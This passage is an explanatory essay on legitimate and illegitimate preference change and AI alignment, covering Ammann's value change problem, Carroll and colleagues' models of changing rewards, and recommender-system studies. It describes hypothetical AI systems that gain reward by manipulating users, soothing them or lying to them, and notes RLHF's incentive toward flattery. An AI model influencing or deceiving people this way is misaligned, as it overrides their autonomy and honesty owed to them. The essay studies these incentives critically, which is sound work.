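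It is also unclear which earlier self should approve a change. In a thought experiment that Scott Alexander discussed in 2012, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. He might accept, since he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone. But he would then be slightly more willing to take a second pill, and could eventually become a murderer. He would approve of each pill when he took it, but at the start he would never have approved of the final result. In the same way, an assistant that got Mara's agreement to one small change each month could lead her to adopt almost any values. Requiring her original self to approve the whole sequence would prevent this, but at sixty she would then need her twenty-five-year-old self's permission to change.

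### Meta-preferences

Another proposal is to ask which preferences the person wants to have. This works well for Frankfurt's addict, who wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to rule him. It also explains why it is fine to help Jane learn to love string quartets if she prefers pop but wants her taste to change.

Meta-preferences can have bad origins too. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagined a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she felt no resistance to obeying. If her meta-preference decides the matter, she should get rid of the resistance. Friedman thought she might be more autonomous if she acted on the resistance and revised the wish to be obedient. Colburn adds that the wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women few options.

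Pettigrew points out that meta-preferences often change along with the preferences we would use them to evaluate. If he adopted a child, he would also come to prefer being someone who puts that child first. So which preferences he wants to have may depend on whether he is asked before or after adopting.

Franklin and colleagues accept that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone's vague wish to like opera is a poor reason to cancel their football subscription. This qualification doesn't help in Friedman's case, because the woman's wish to be obedient is strong.

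Kanwal and Tran propose a related constraint, which they call inner coherence. They divide preferences into layers, from immediate wants through goals and identity to abstract values, and limit how much the layers may conflict over time:

Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup> · D<sub>coh</sub>(θ<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) ≤ ε.

D<sub>coh</sub> is the disagreement between the layers at time *t*, when the person has preferences θ<sub>*t*</sub> and is in situation *s*<sub>*t*</sub>. The factor γ can give less weight to conflict further in the future. If an assistant persuaded Friedman's obedient wife to enjoy washing up, her conflict would fall, and the constraint would give no reason to object. Jane would have months of conflict between wanting to love quartets and wanting to hear pop, so a strict limit on conflict would discourage the assistant from helping her. Coherence is therefore a doubtful measure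 of whether a change is legitimate.

Franklin and colleagues also describe "preference-change preferences", or preferences about how preferences form. For example, Mara might be happy to become a vegetarian but refuse to become one through hypnosis. They think laws against certain methods of influence express such preferences, and cite the draft EU AI Act's ban on harmful subliminal techniques. The version enacted in 2024 also covers some manipulative and deceptive techniques. These preferences seem more useful than other meta-preferences for judging outside influence, because people who disagree about which values to have can still agree that nobody should change someone's values by deceit.

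### Being able to direct the change

Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far the person directs the process, and on whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz after any concert. Elsa may have gone to her first few meetings freely, but the cult then undermined her ability to choose. Ammann offers this as a starting point and accepts that it leaves some cases unsettled, including Finley's.

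This test doesn't depend on whether the person approves of the change at any single moment. The man whose friend argued with him about votes for women could have walked away or argued back, so his change of mind was legitimate even if he would have hated the prospect of it beforehand.

The test works poorly for changes that people can't stop halfway. Someone might ask a clinic to lock away her phone for six weeks to break a gambling habit, then demand it back in the second week. If the clinic refuses, she can't redirect the process, but it would be odd to call the process illegitimate for that reason, because she set it up herself.

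Pettigrew explains why binding a future self is a puzzle for theories of autonomy. In his example, he would like to spend five minutes on social media, but knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. If > means "preferred to", his preferences are

at 1:00 pm: 5 minutes > none > 30 minutes

at 1:05 pm, if he has logged on: 30 minutes > 5 minutes > none.

He can install an app that logs him off after five minutes. This gives him what he wanted at 1:00 but removes the option he will prefer at 1:05. The app reduces his autonomy if autonomy belongs to the self that exists at each moment, but if it belongs to the whole person, the app may help him lead a life that he largely endorses. Pettigrew doesn't offer a solution. Siding with the earlier self is natural here because the temptation is brief and his original preference returns at 1:31. It would be much harder to side with the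 earlier self of a woman who had bound herself at twenty never to change her religion.

Being free to stop may also not be enough to protect someone. If the cult had already made Elsa afraid of life outside, it could leave its doors unlocked without losing her. Being able to direct a change therefore has to include a realistic chance of coming to want something different. For that, Elsa might need time away and friends outside the group.

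Some changes that nobody directs are not objectionable. The bereaved person in Strohmaier and Messerli's example lost interest in parties without choosing to, but no one treated him badly. Ammann's test therefore seems more useful for limiting what people and AI systems may do to someone than for judging every change in a person's life. An assistant can ask whether it is leaving Mara able to direct her own development even when it can't tell whether all her past changes were legitimate.

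### Applying the tests

The tests give different results for changed beliefs, new experience, reflection and voluntary change.

| Kind of change | Is she glad afterwards? | Would she have agreed beforehand? | Does it fit her meta-preferences? | Could she direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Usually, if the belief is true | Usually, because she wanted accurate beliefs | Yes, if she wants to know and nobody deceived her | Yes, if she could check the evidence |
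| New experience | Often, but the experience may have produced her approval | Often not, if it changes what she cares about | Yes, if she wanted to be open to such a change | Yes for a month of lentils, but not for having a child |
| Reflection | Usually, though she may dislike the conclusion | Not always, because the conclusion might have shocked her | Yes, if she trusts this way of thinking | Yes, unless someone else controlled which questions she considered |
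| Voluntary change | Usually, if she succeeds | Yes to the attempt, but she can't yet fully grasp the new value | Yes, because she set out from a meta-preference | Yes, for as long as she can give up |

Preference changes that come from changed beliefs are the easiest to judge. If Mara gives up meat after reading a sound study, the change passes all four tests. If her assistant showed her an alarming study and hid a reassuring one, she might be glad of the change until she found out, but she would never have agreed to have the evidence selected that way.

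The tests disagree most about transformative experience, because Mara's approval may change and she may not be able to turn back. Being unable to reverse the change doesn't make it illegitimate if she chose freely to have a child and knew that it might change her. But if someone tricked her into it, her later happiness doesn't make the trick acceptable. In both cases, how the change began matters more than whether she can reverse it.

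No single test reliably separates legitimate from illegitimate value change. It makes most sense to judge an AI system's influence first by the methods it uses and the control it leaves to the person, because designers can examine both before anyone's values have changed. Whether people approve of the change afterwards is still useful evidence, especially when they do not.

### Ammann's value change problem

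*The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts by Ammann, builds these ideas into an argument about AI alignment:

1. Human values are malleable.
2. Some value changes are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will become better able to do so.
4. Therefore, alignment has to ensure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change.

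Ammann's main argument for the first premise is that people have limited minds and keep meeting things they have never considered, so they can't already have values about all of them. New contraceptives, for example, raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women that earlier generations had not faced in the same form. Ammann answers the objection that a person's later values were latent all along with the example of a child who hates violence. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a powerful state can keep the peace. If the child's experiences determine which, the adult's values were not fixed in advance.

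The second premise relies on cases like Daniel's and Elsa's. It requires only that such cases really differ, and people can recognise the difference without agreeing on a criterion. Disagreement about criteria therefore doesn't refute the premise, but it makes the conclusion harder to act on, because developers can't build a system to respect a difference they can't describe.

Few people would dispute the third premise, since any system that chooses what people read or answers their questions can affect what they come to value. The size of these effects is a separate, empirical question.

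To reach the conclusion, Ammann also needs the moral claim that it is wrong both to cause illegitimate changes and to block legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, her abstract for a 2023 workshop, treats both as part of the problem. It is less obvious that blocking a change wrongs anyone, because a person may never miss a value she didn't acquire. Ammann appeals to people's freedom to shape their own lives, and to John Stuart Mill's argument that because people have often been mistaken about what is valuable, they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds. This seems right, since a society that stopped people from exploring new ways of living would wrong them even if it satisfied every want they already had.

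An AI system could block value change without persuading anyone. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which stating a value as an explicit measure narrows people's attention to what the measure captures. Students who concentrate on grades, for example, may stop noticing whether they are curious. Ammann applies this idea to a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. A human recruiter might read an unusual application and realise that the company had been looking for the wrong qualities. A system that scores applicants by the existing criteria would discard the application, and the company would lose that chance to reconsider its criteria.

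An assistant that ordered only beef for Mara could have the same effect without manipulating her. So developers can't avoid Ammann's problem just by telling a system to leave people's values alone.

### Should terminal values ever change?

Some critics reject Ammann's first premise. They argue that a person's terminal values, meaning what she values for its own sake, are by definition values she doesn't want to lose. If she is happy for a value to change, it must have been instrumental. Her opinions about society may change, for example, but only because she has deeper, permanent values about how such opinions should develop. On this view, an aligned system should identify her terminal values and make sure they never change.

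People who care about something usually have reason to want their future selves to care about it too. For example, a mother would have good reason to refuse a pill that would make her stop loving her child and feel content about it.

But a reason to resist a change doesn't show that the change would be wrong. The man who opposed women's votes might have valued male authority for its own sake and wanted to keep valuing it forever. The critics' argument would protect him as much as it protects the mother, because it relies entirely on what the earlier self wants.

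The critics also admit that real people aren't coherent enough to have unchangeable terminal values. One can always suppose a fixed value underneath, as Stigler and Becker did for music lovers. Ammann objects that such an explanation fits anything, so it would not help an assistant decide what to suggest to Daniel.

In the most plausible version of the view, a person's permanent values include rules about how their other values may change. Mara might accept changes that come from argument and experience but not from drugs or deception. To find her permanent values, an assistant would then have to work out which kinds of change she regards as legitimate, the question the critics hoped to avoid. Even these rules may need revising. Friedman's obedient wife might say that nothing should ever weaken her obedience, and a system that treated this rule as permanent would help keep her from questioning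 what her upbringing had taught her.

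## Which of a person's successive preferences to serve

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that request and help her order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to introduce their formal study of changing preferences. Nobody has drugged or deceived Alice, and both requests are clearly hers, so the assistant can't use a test of legitimate value change to decide which one to follow.

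If Alice asked for the ban because she had misread a blood test, the assistant can tell her so. If she is only hungry, it can offer her something else and ask again later. The choice is hard when she knows the same facts as before and isn't especially hungry, but has come to care less about living to ninety and more about enjoying her meals.

The assistant may also have helped change Alice's preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine that developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and that it learned to soothe her worries about her health because this satisfied her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self, who asked for the ban, might have been horrified.

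### Present wishes and old instructions

The simplest answer is to serve whatever Alice wants now, which means she gets her fast food. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Parfit discussed a similar view, the present-aim theory, on which what people have most reason to do depends on what they want when they act. The main objection is that Alice made her first request to guard against this very change, and if only present wishes count, nobody can leave an instruction that still holds after their wishes change.

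Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a large estate. He wants to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he does ask, and many people feel that she should keep her promise even though he now wants her to break it.

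Always following the earlier self's preferences is no better. Pettigrew describes a theory called resolute choice, under which a person should pick the plan that is best by their present preferences and then follow it exactly. If Alice's plan covered her whole life, she could never act on a new preference. Pettigrew doubts that the "dead hand of the past" should have that much control.

Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that aren't, which helps with some cases. A person who wants to go swimming this evening usually wants to only if she still feels like it when evening comes. She may, however, want to be honest and healthy in the future even if she has become dishonest and lazy by then, an example from Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007). Alice's first request was unconditional, since it mentioned her future requests.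 Most instructions don't specify whether they should still apply after a change of mind, and an assistant could ask when it receives them. But even if Alice meant her ban to outlast a change of mind, it doesn't follow that she was entitled to bind her later self.

### Each preference for its own time

One could instead let each preference govern only the time at which the person has it. What Alice wants on Tuesday would decide Tuesday's dinner, and nobody would have to rank that preference against what she wanted last month. This works well for conditional desires, but many of the things people care about most take years to achieve. If Alice at forty wants to be healthy at seventy, her success depends partly on how she eats in the years between, which she can't change once she is seventy.

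Bykvist examines a related problem about whole lives. He imagines someone choosing between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing folk fiddle in Sweden, who will prefer whichever life she chooses. He also imagines an unmarried person who will prefer being single if she marries, because marriage will give her perfectionist ideals, and will prefer being married if she stays single. Judging the lives by the preferences the person ends up with cannot help someone who is still deciding, because the fiddler's life is best if she becomes a fiddler and the philosopher's is best if she becomes a philosopher.

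He also shows that two natural assumptions can contradict each other. In the table below, a positive number means that a person favours a life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral.

| | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life B | 8 | 6 |

Suppose someone prefers life A to life B whichever she leads, but would favour B while leading it and wouldn't favour A while leading A. Her stable preference makes A seem better for her. But if a life is good for someone exactly when she favours it while leading it, then B is good for her and A isn't, so A can't be better. Bykvist gives up the assumption that stable comparative preferences decide which life is better. He compares how strongly she would favour each life while leading it, which is 6 for B and 0 for A, so B is better. *Can Unstable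 Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (Bykvist 2010) develops the same problem.

Bykvist's answer is attractive when a person would hate one life and love the other, but it is risky as an instruction to an AI system. Suppose Alice would rate a life of careful eating at 5, and the assistant could soothe her into rating a life of fast food at 20. By Bykvist's comparison, the second life is better for her. He avoids the worst results by counting only preferences that are rational, autonomous and authentic, but someone has to decide whether soothed preferences qualify. He also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, which leaves out conflicts like the one between Alice's preferences in one month and in another.

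### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person as something like a group whose members live at different times. It proposes that the self making a decision should use a weighted average of the utilities of the person's past, present and future selves.

Mara's decision about parenthood shows how this works. By her present preferences, life without a child scores 8 and life with a child scores 5, and as a parent she would give life with a child a 9. If she stays childless she keeps her present preferences, so that life scores 8 whatever the weights are. Leaving out her past selves, and giving weight *w* to the self she would be as a parent, life with a child scores

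(1 − *w*) · 5 + *w* · 9 = 5 + 4*w*.

This is more than 8 only if *w* is above 0.75. With equal weights she would stay childless.

The main objection is that the result depends on how much weight each self gets, and nobody knows how to set the weights. Pettigrew himself asks whether past selves must count at all and whether some selves, such as the present one, should count for more than others.

An AI system adds a further problem because it may be able to change the ratings. With *w* at only 0.2, life with a child scores 5.8, and Mara should not have one. If the assistant could make her love parenthood enough to rate it 25, the score would rise to 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 25 = 9, and by the average she should have a child. An assistant that is guided by this average has an incentive to make the future self enthusiastic enough to change the result, whenever that self has any positive weight.

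### Markov decision processes with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues put these choices into the mathematics that AI researchers use. A Markov decision process is a model of a system that acts repeatedly in a changing world. It has four parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in, such as what is in Alice's kitchen;
- A, the set of actions the system can take, such as ordering a salad;
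- T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- R(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward for that step.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A rule for choosing actions is a policy, written π. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total,

E<sub>π</sub>[Σ R(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)],

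where the sum runs over *H* steps. *H* is the horizon, or how far ahead the system looks.

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set Θ of states of mind that the person could be in. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, and the transition rule becomes

T(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, θ<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>).

An action can change Alice's preferences as well as the state of her kitchen, and she can score the same dinner differently under different preferences. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Designers then have to choose an objective, a rule for scoring an entire history of actions and states of mind.

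Treating Alice's mind as part of the state and keeping a single reward function doesn't settle which of her preferences to serve. That function must still score tonight's burger, and if it uses her mind as it is tonight, the designer has already decided to judge each moment by the preferences she has then. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any chosen objective if the state records everything that has happened so far. Being able to represent an objective this way is therefore no reason to prefer it to another.

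### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if the system stops. The scores for each step are as follows.

| Bob's state of mind | The system leaves him alone | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
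| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stopped believing.

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by Bob's state of mind at that step. Leaving him alone earns 10 per step, or 10*H* over *H* steps. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of −100 + 100(*H* − 1).

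| Steps | Leave him alone | Influence him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob pays from the third step. The system has an influence incentive, because changing his preferences is part of the best strategy for its objective. (A summary in the paper's appendix lists this influence as the best policy at every horizon, but that doesn't fit these scores.)

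A defender of real-time reward could say that natural Bob should have scored becoming a conspiracy theorist lower than −100 if it is so bad for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that natural Bob would then have to set his score according to how long the system plans to run, so that it outweighs his later enthusiasm. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

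Maximizing real-time reward can even lead a system to do something that every version of the person opposes. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who, in one state of mind, gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Influence moves the person into a second state, where the scores are 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. Starting in the first state, leaving the person alone for ten steps earns 50, but influencing them for nine steps and stopping at the tenth earns 0 + 8 · 20 + 25 = 185. The system gains by keeping the person in the state with higher scores. Defending this requires believing that the scores measure welfare on a common scale, and that higher welfare justifies overriding a unanimous objection.

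### Derek, who wanted to be a poet

The obvious remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. A system that ignores Bob's later opinions would gain nothing by making them more favorable. If Bob starts in his natural state, this remedy works, and the system leaves him alone.

Serving Bob's initial preferences works badly if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned them. The system then keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it influences him to believe them again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him for his preferences again every year may not help, because after a year of this he could sincerely ask for more.

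Serving someone's initial preferences can require changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man they call Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if being one wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing to pursue this, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and rate it −10 per step.

Suppose ambitious Derek gives each step as a poet 20 and each step of his ordinary life 0. Ten steps as an unhappy poet then total 200 by his initial preferences, but −100 by the scores he gives at the time. An assistant that maximises initial reward will make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it can. It would do the same if he gave life as a poet −1,000 per step, because it ignores his new scores.

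Derek's preferences changed because the life he wanted changes the people who live it, not because the assistant set out to change them. There is a case for encouraging him at first, because he said he wanted to write even if it made him unhappy, and a good friend might take him at his word. It is much harder to defend keeping him at it for years after he has tried the life and come to dislike it.

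### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. In the table, *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(θ) is the score the person gives to step *t* when in state of mind θ. Each sum runs over all steps. "Inaction" is a policy under which the system does nothing, and a person's "natural" preferences are the ones they would develop under that policy.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it seems attractive | How it fails |
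|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(θ<sub>*t*</sub>) | The person living through a moment should judge it | It pays to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Σ *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(θ<sub>*H*</sub>) | People often judge better in retrospect | It pays to influence Bob even over a single step, since only his last opinion counts |
| Initial reward | Σ *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(θ<sub>0</sub>) | The system gains nothing from approval it produces later | It locks in early preferences, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
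| Natural shifts reward | Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ<sub>*t*</sub> = θ under inaction) · *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(θ) | It allows for growth that would have happened anyway | Derek would have stayed ambitious, so it makes him a poet too |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(θ<sub>*t*</sub>), but only with policies that leave preferences to develop as under inaction | It rules out influence altogether | It also rules out good influence, and often leaves nothing to do |
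| Myopic reward | *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(θ<sub>*t*</sub>) for the current step only | A system that can't see the future can't plan to exploit it | It serves clickbait, makes Derek a poet, and can't pursue useful long-term plans |
| Privileged reward | Σ *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(θ\*), where θ\* is a chosen state of mind | It is right if θ\* is the right judge | Someone has to choose θ\*, and serving it can still change the person |
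| ParetoUD | No single total: every θ must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and at least as good for all | No version of the person loses by having the system | One dissenting version can block everything |

Coherent extrapolated volition is a kind of privileged reward that scores actions by what people would want after ideal reflection. The name ParetoUD combines two terms. "Pareto efficiency" is the economists' term for the last condition in the table, and "unambiguous desirability" is the requirement that no version of the person prefers inaction.

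Some of these objectives resemble current practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, since people click according to their state of mind at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to final reward, because people judge an output after it may have persuaded or flattered them, but they also list it under myopic reward. These comparisons are loose and depend on simplifying assumptions, but they explain why a system might learn to flatter people even though no developer asked for it.

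Under final reward, Derek has an especially odd life because he would end up approving of years that he mostly disliked. The best policy pushes him to write at every step except the last, presumably so that he is ambitious again when he judges the whole period.

ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward do best in the paper's examples. Carroll and colleagues don't mark either as clearly undesirable in any case they tabulate. But both usually succeed by having the AI do nothing. By natural Bob's reward function, showing him a single conspiracy video scores 110 lower than inaction. ParetoUD rules the video out however much influenced Bob gains, because it doesn't trade one version of him against another. This seems right for conspiracy theories. But a therapy chatbot or a teacher exists to change people, and a student who would rather not learn algebra could veto the course.

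Both objectives also depend on what counts as inaction. Silence is a natural choice for an assistant that only answers questions, but a news feed has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If the company running the feed could choose the baseline, it could define its current ranking as inaction, and the ranking would then be measured as having no influence on users.

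They define influence broadly. A system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing, whether or not the system benefits. Other researchers reserve "incentive" for cases in which a system benefits from the change itself. In that narrower sense, Derek's assistant has no direct incentive to make him unhappy, and his unhappiness is a side effect. The narrower usage is better for explaining what training rewards, but the broader one is more useful for deciding whether to deploy the system, because Derek is just as unhappy whether or not the assistant benefits from the change.

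### Long and short horizons

Influencing Bob increases reward only from the third step, so a system that looks one or two steps ahead might protect him. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues partly explains why. It covers situations with a finite number of states, two possible reward functions and no chance events, where one action permanently changes the person. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always make the change.

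This is because changing someone causes a one-time loss and a recurring gain. If the change loses *C* compared with leaving the person alone and then gains *g* at each later step, it produces a net gain once the number of later steps exceeds *C*/*g*. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can recover, but the same arithmetic applies. Changing him loses 110 and then gains 90 per step, so it breaks even after 110/90, or about 1.2, later steps. Even if the initial loss were 9,000, it would break even after 100.

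The theorem doesn't show that the change is bad. A system with a long horizon would also teach a reluctant child to read, which has an early cost and a lasting benefit. The problem is that a system maximizing real-time reward would make both changes for the same reason.

Shortening the horizon can reduce influence or increase it. Some kinds of influence take too many steps to carry out within a short horizon, and others no longer bring enough reward to be worthwhile, as with Bob. But a short horizon can also hide the later drawbacks of influence. Clickbait earns a click now and makes people distrust later recommendations, so a system that looks one step ahead will serve clickbait that a system with a longer horizon might avoid. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

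Some influence yields more reward than inaction only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's examples, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence has the higher total only for horizons of six to fifteen steps. Its total is 4 against 5 for inaction at five steps, 10 against 6 at six, 19 against 15 at fifteen, and 15 against 16 at sixteen. A designer who lengthened the horizon from three steps to ten to discourage clickbait could therefore make this influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues worry that a longer horizon might have a similar effect in real recommender systems, discouraging clickbait but allowing the system to find ways of making people addicted. Whether such systems do find them is an empirical question.

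It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. A recommender might choose one video at a time but aim to maximise the length of the viewing session. That length depends on what the system recommends next, so each time developers retrain it on new data, it learns to choose videos that work well with its later choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that after enough rounds of simple retraining, it should behave like a system that plans the whole session, even though each choice looks short-sighted.

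### When only beliefs change

All these results treat Bob's state of mind as a single object. Carroll and colleagues let θ include preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how a person scores an action, because current methods of learning rewards pick up all of these together. But the formalism then can't distinguish a Bob who has acquired new values from one who has been misinformed.

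If what Bob wants depends on whether the conspiracy is real, a change of belief could produce every number in his table without any change in his underlying preferences.

| | The system leaves him alone | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The conspiracy is not real | 10 | −100 |
| The conspiracy is real | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob is certain that it isn't real and uses the top row, while Influenced Bob is certain that it is and uses the bottom row. If the evidence supports a 1% probability that it's real, an assistant that serves Bob's informed preferences values the videos at 0.01 · 100 − 0.99 · 100 = −98 and leaving him alone at −0.01 · 100 + 0.99 · 10 = 8.9, so it leaves him alone. It does this whichever Bob it is serving, because both want the same things.

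When only beliefs change, several of the eight objectives fail in ways that can be fixed. Real-time and final reward give the AI an incentive to deceive Bob because they use scores based on his mistaken beliefs. Initial reward locks in whatever errors he began with. ParetoUD lets a mistaken version of a person block something she would want if she knew more. For example, the Mara who thinks meat carries a 2% risk prefers it to lentils, so she could veto lentils even if the evidence supported 12%. Scoring every step by the person's wants and the best available evidence removes all three problems. This is a form of privileged reward, but choosing θ\* no longer means ranking one set of values above another. A longer horizon is also less dangerous, since persuading Bob of something false no longer raises the score of each later video.

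The usual difficulties with informed preferences remain. The system has to separate Bob's beliefs from his wants, and Lang and Forré's 2025 method can do this only if his beliefs are already known. The system's estimate of the evidence could also be wrong, and overriding Bob's requests could still fail to respect him.

The objective still allows one kind of deception. Suppose Mara knows the risk is 12% but keeps giving in to bacon, and would stop if her assistant told her the risk was 50%. Judged by her own wants and the true risk, she would be better off believing the lie, so an assistant scored only on her meals would score higher by telling it. Carroll and colleagues note that designers who model beliefs separately would need to stop a system from worsening those beliefs to raise its score. Scoring by the evidence stops a system from raising its score by making Mara easier to please. To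 stop it from lying for her own good, designers need a rule about honesty or an objective that lowers the score when she is deceived.

Derek's case is harder to resolve because he wants to write even if it makes him unhappy. If he wanted to be a poet because he expected to enjoy it, the assistant should tell him that he probably wouldn't enjoy it, and he would change his mind. But if his values change after he becomes a poet, correcting his beliefs doesn't show whether his earlier or later values should count.

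### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues use another example to argue that no formula will be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, or leave her alone. If it nudges her, she becomes energised and then wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. When energised, she scores them at −100 and 100. Bob's scores were the same.

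Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. But a formula that uses only the scores and the way actions change them will give the same result in both cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to identify the right behaviour from the mathematical structure alone, even if there is a right answer. They don't insist that the trainer should nudge Diana, since she might reasonably want it to respect her wish to rest.

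Part of the difficulty is that the formalism has no separate variables for beliefs, tiredness and values. A model that had them could treat the two cases differently if influenced Bob has a false belief and Diana is only tired. Carroll and colleagues agree that changes in belief and passing states such as fullness probably shouldn't count as changes in reward, but they doubt that anyone can make this distinction reliably in practice. That is a serious problem for a system that learns from clicks, and a smaller one for an assistant that can ask Diana whether she is tired or has lost interest in exercise.

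Better labels would not always tell a model which preference to serve. In the hard version of Alice's story, she has no false beliefs and isn't hungry or tired. A model that correctly labelled her change as a change in values would still need a rule for choosing between her two requests.

Kanwal and Tran's 2026 test of whether a person is dissatisfied afterwards doesn't provide that rule. It relies on the person's final preferences, so it has the same weakness as final reward. An assistant that soothed Alice thoroughly would pass the test.

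Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can also score changes in their own preferences. Alice could then give 0 to losing interest in her diet after a year's thought, and −100 to losing it because the assistant soothed her. This would let her earlier self restrict the assistant's methods without deciding what she eats for the rest of her life. After being soothed, Alice might score the soothing differently, so designers would still have to choose when to ask her. But they could ask before the assistant had any influence, and choosing when to ask would be a narrower question than choosing which Alice to obey.

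They don't think the lack of a perfect objective makes helpful assistants impossible. People help friends whose preferences change, usually in ways both find acceptable, without a theory of which self to serve. The comparison is reasonable, but a friend who talked Alice out of her diet would affect one person and might have to answer to her later. Developers who choose an objective for millions of users need to know beforehand which kinds of influence it rewards.

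## Evidence that AI systems change people's preferences

Bob, Alice and Derek are fictional, so their scores can't show whether real AI systems change what people want. Researchers have run experiments with thousands of real people, but most measured something easier to observe than preferences. A randomised experiment can show that an AI system made Mara buy less meat, but her receipts won't show whether it changed her beliefs, tastes or values, or only what she buys.

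### Behaviour alone

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 am, the platform promoted clips of celebrities telling them to sleep. People in the campaign used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall that week than a randomly chosen control group. They were still using it more several weeks after the reminders stopped.

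Luo and colleagues think some users had liked celebrity videos all along, and that the reminders didn't give anyone a new taste. The recommender had rarely shown these users such videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. The reminders supplied that data, and the recommender then offered more videos of the same kind. This explanation is plausible, but people who acquired a taste for celebrities from the reminders would also have watched more of them afterwards, so viewing records alone can't show which explanation is right.

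Short experiments can also miss slow changes. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from technology companies, describes an experiment in which YouTube made its home page more varied for over four months. More people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew with time. When the music service Pandora changed how many adverts it played, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. But the Pandora effects need not be changes in preferences, since a listener can give up on the service because of the adverts and still like the music.

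Behaviour can produce preferences as well as result from them. Franklin and colleagues cite research in which new preferences followed people's behaviour, and they say that people tend to prefer activities they find easy. A habit of watching videos at 2 am might therefore create a taste that wasn't there in the first week. Franklin and colleagues reported in 2022 that platforms had widely stopped relying on users' ratings because these predicted behaviour less well than past behaviour did. Companies that do this are poorly placed to notice a change in preferences, because they know much less about what their users want than about what they do.

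### Tastes

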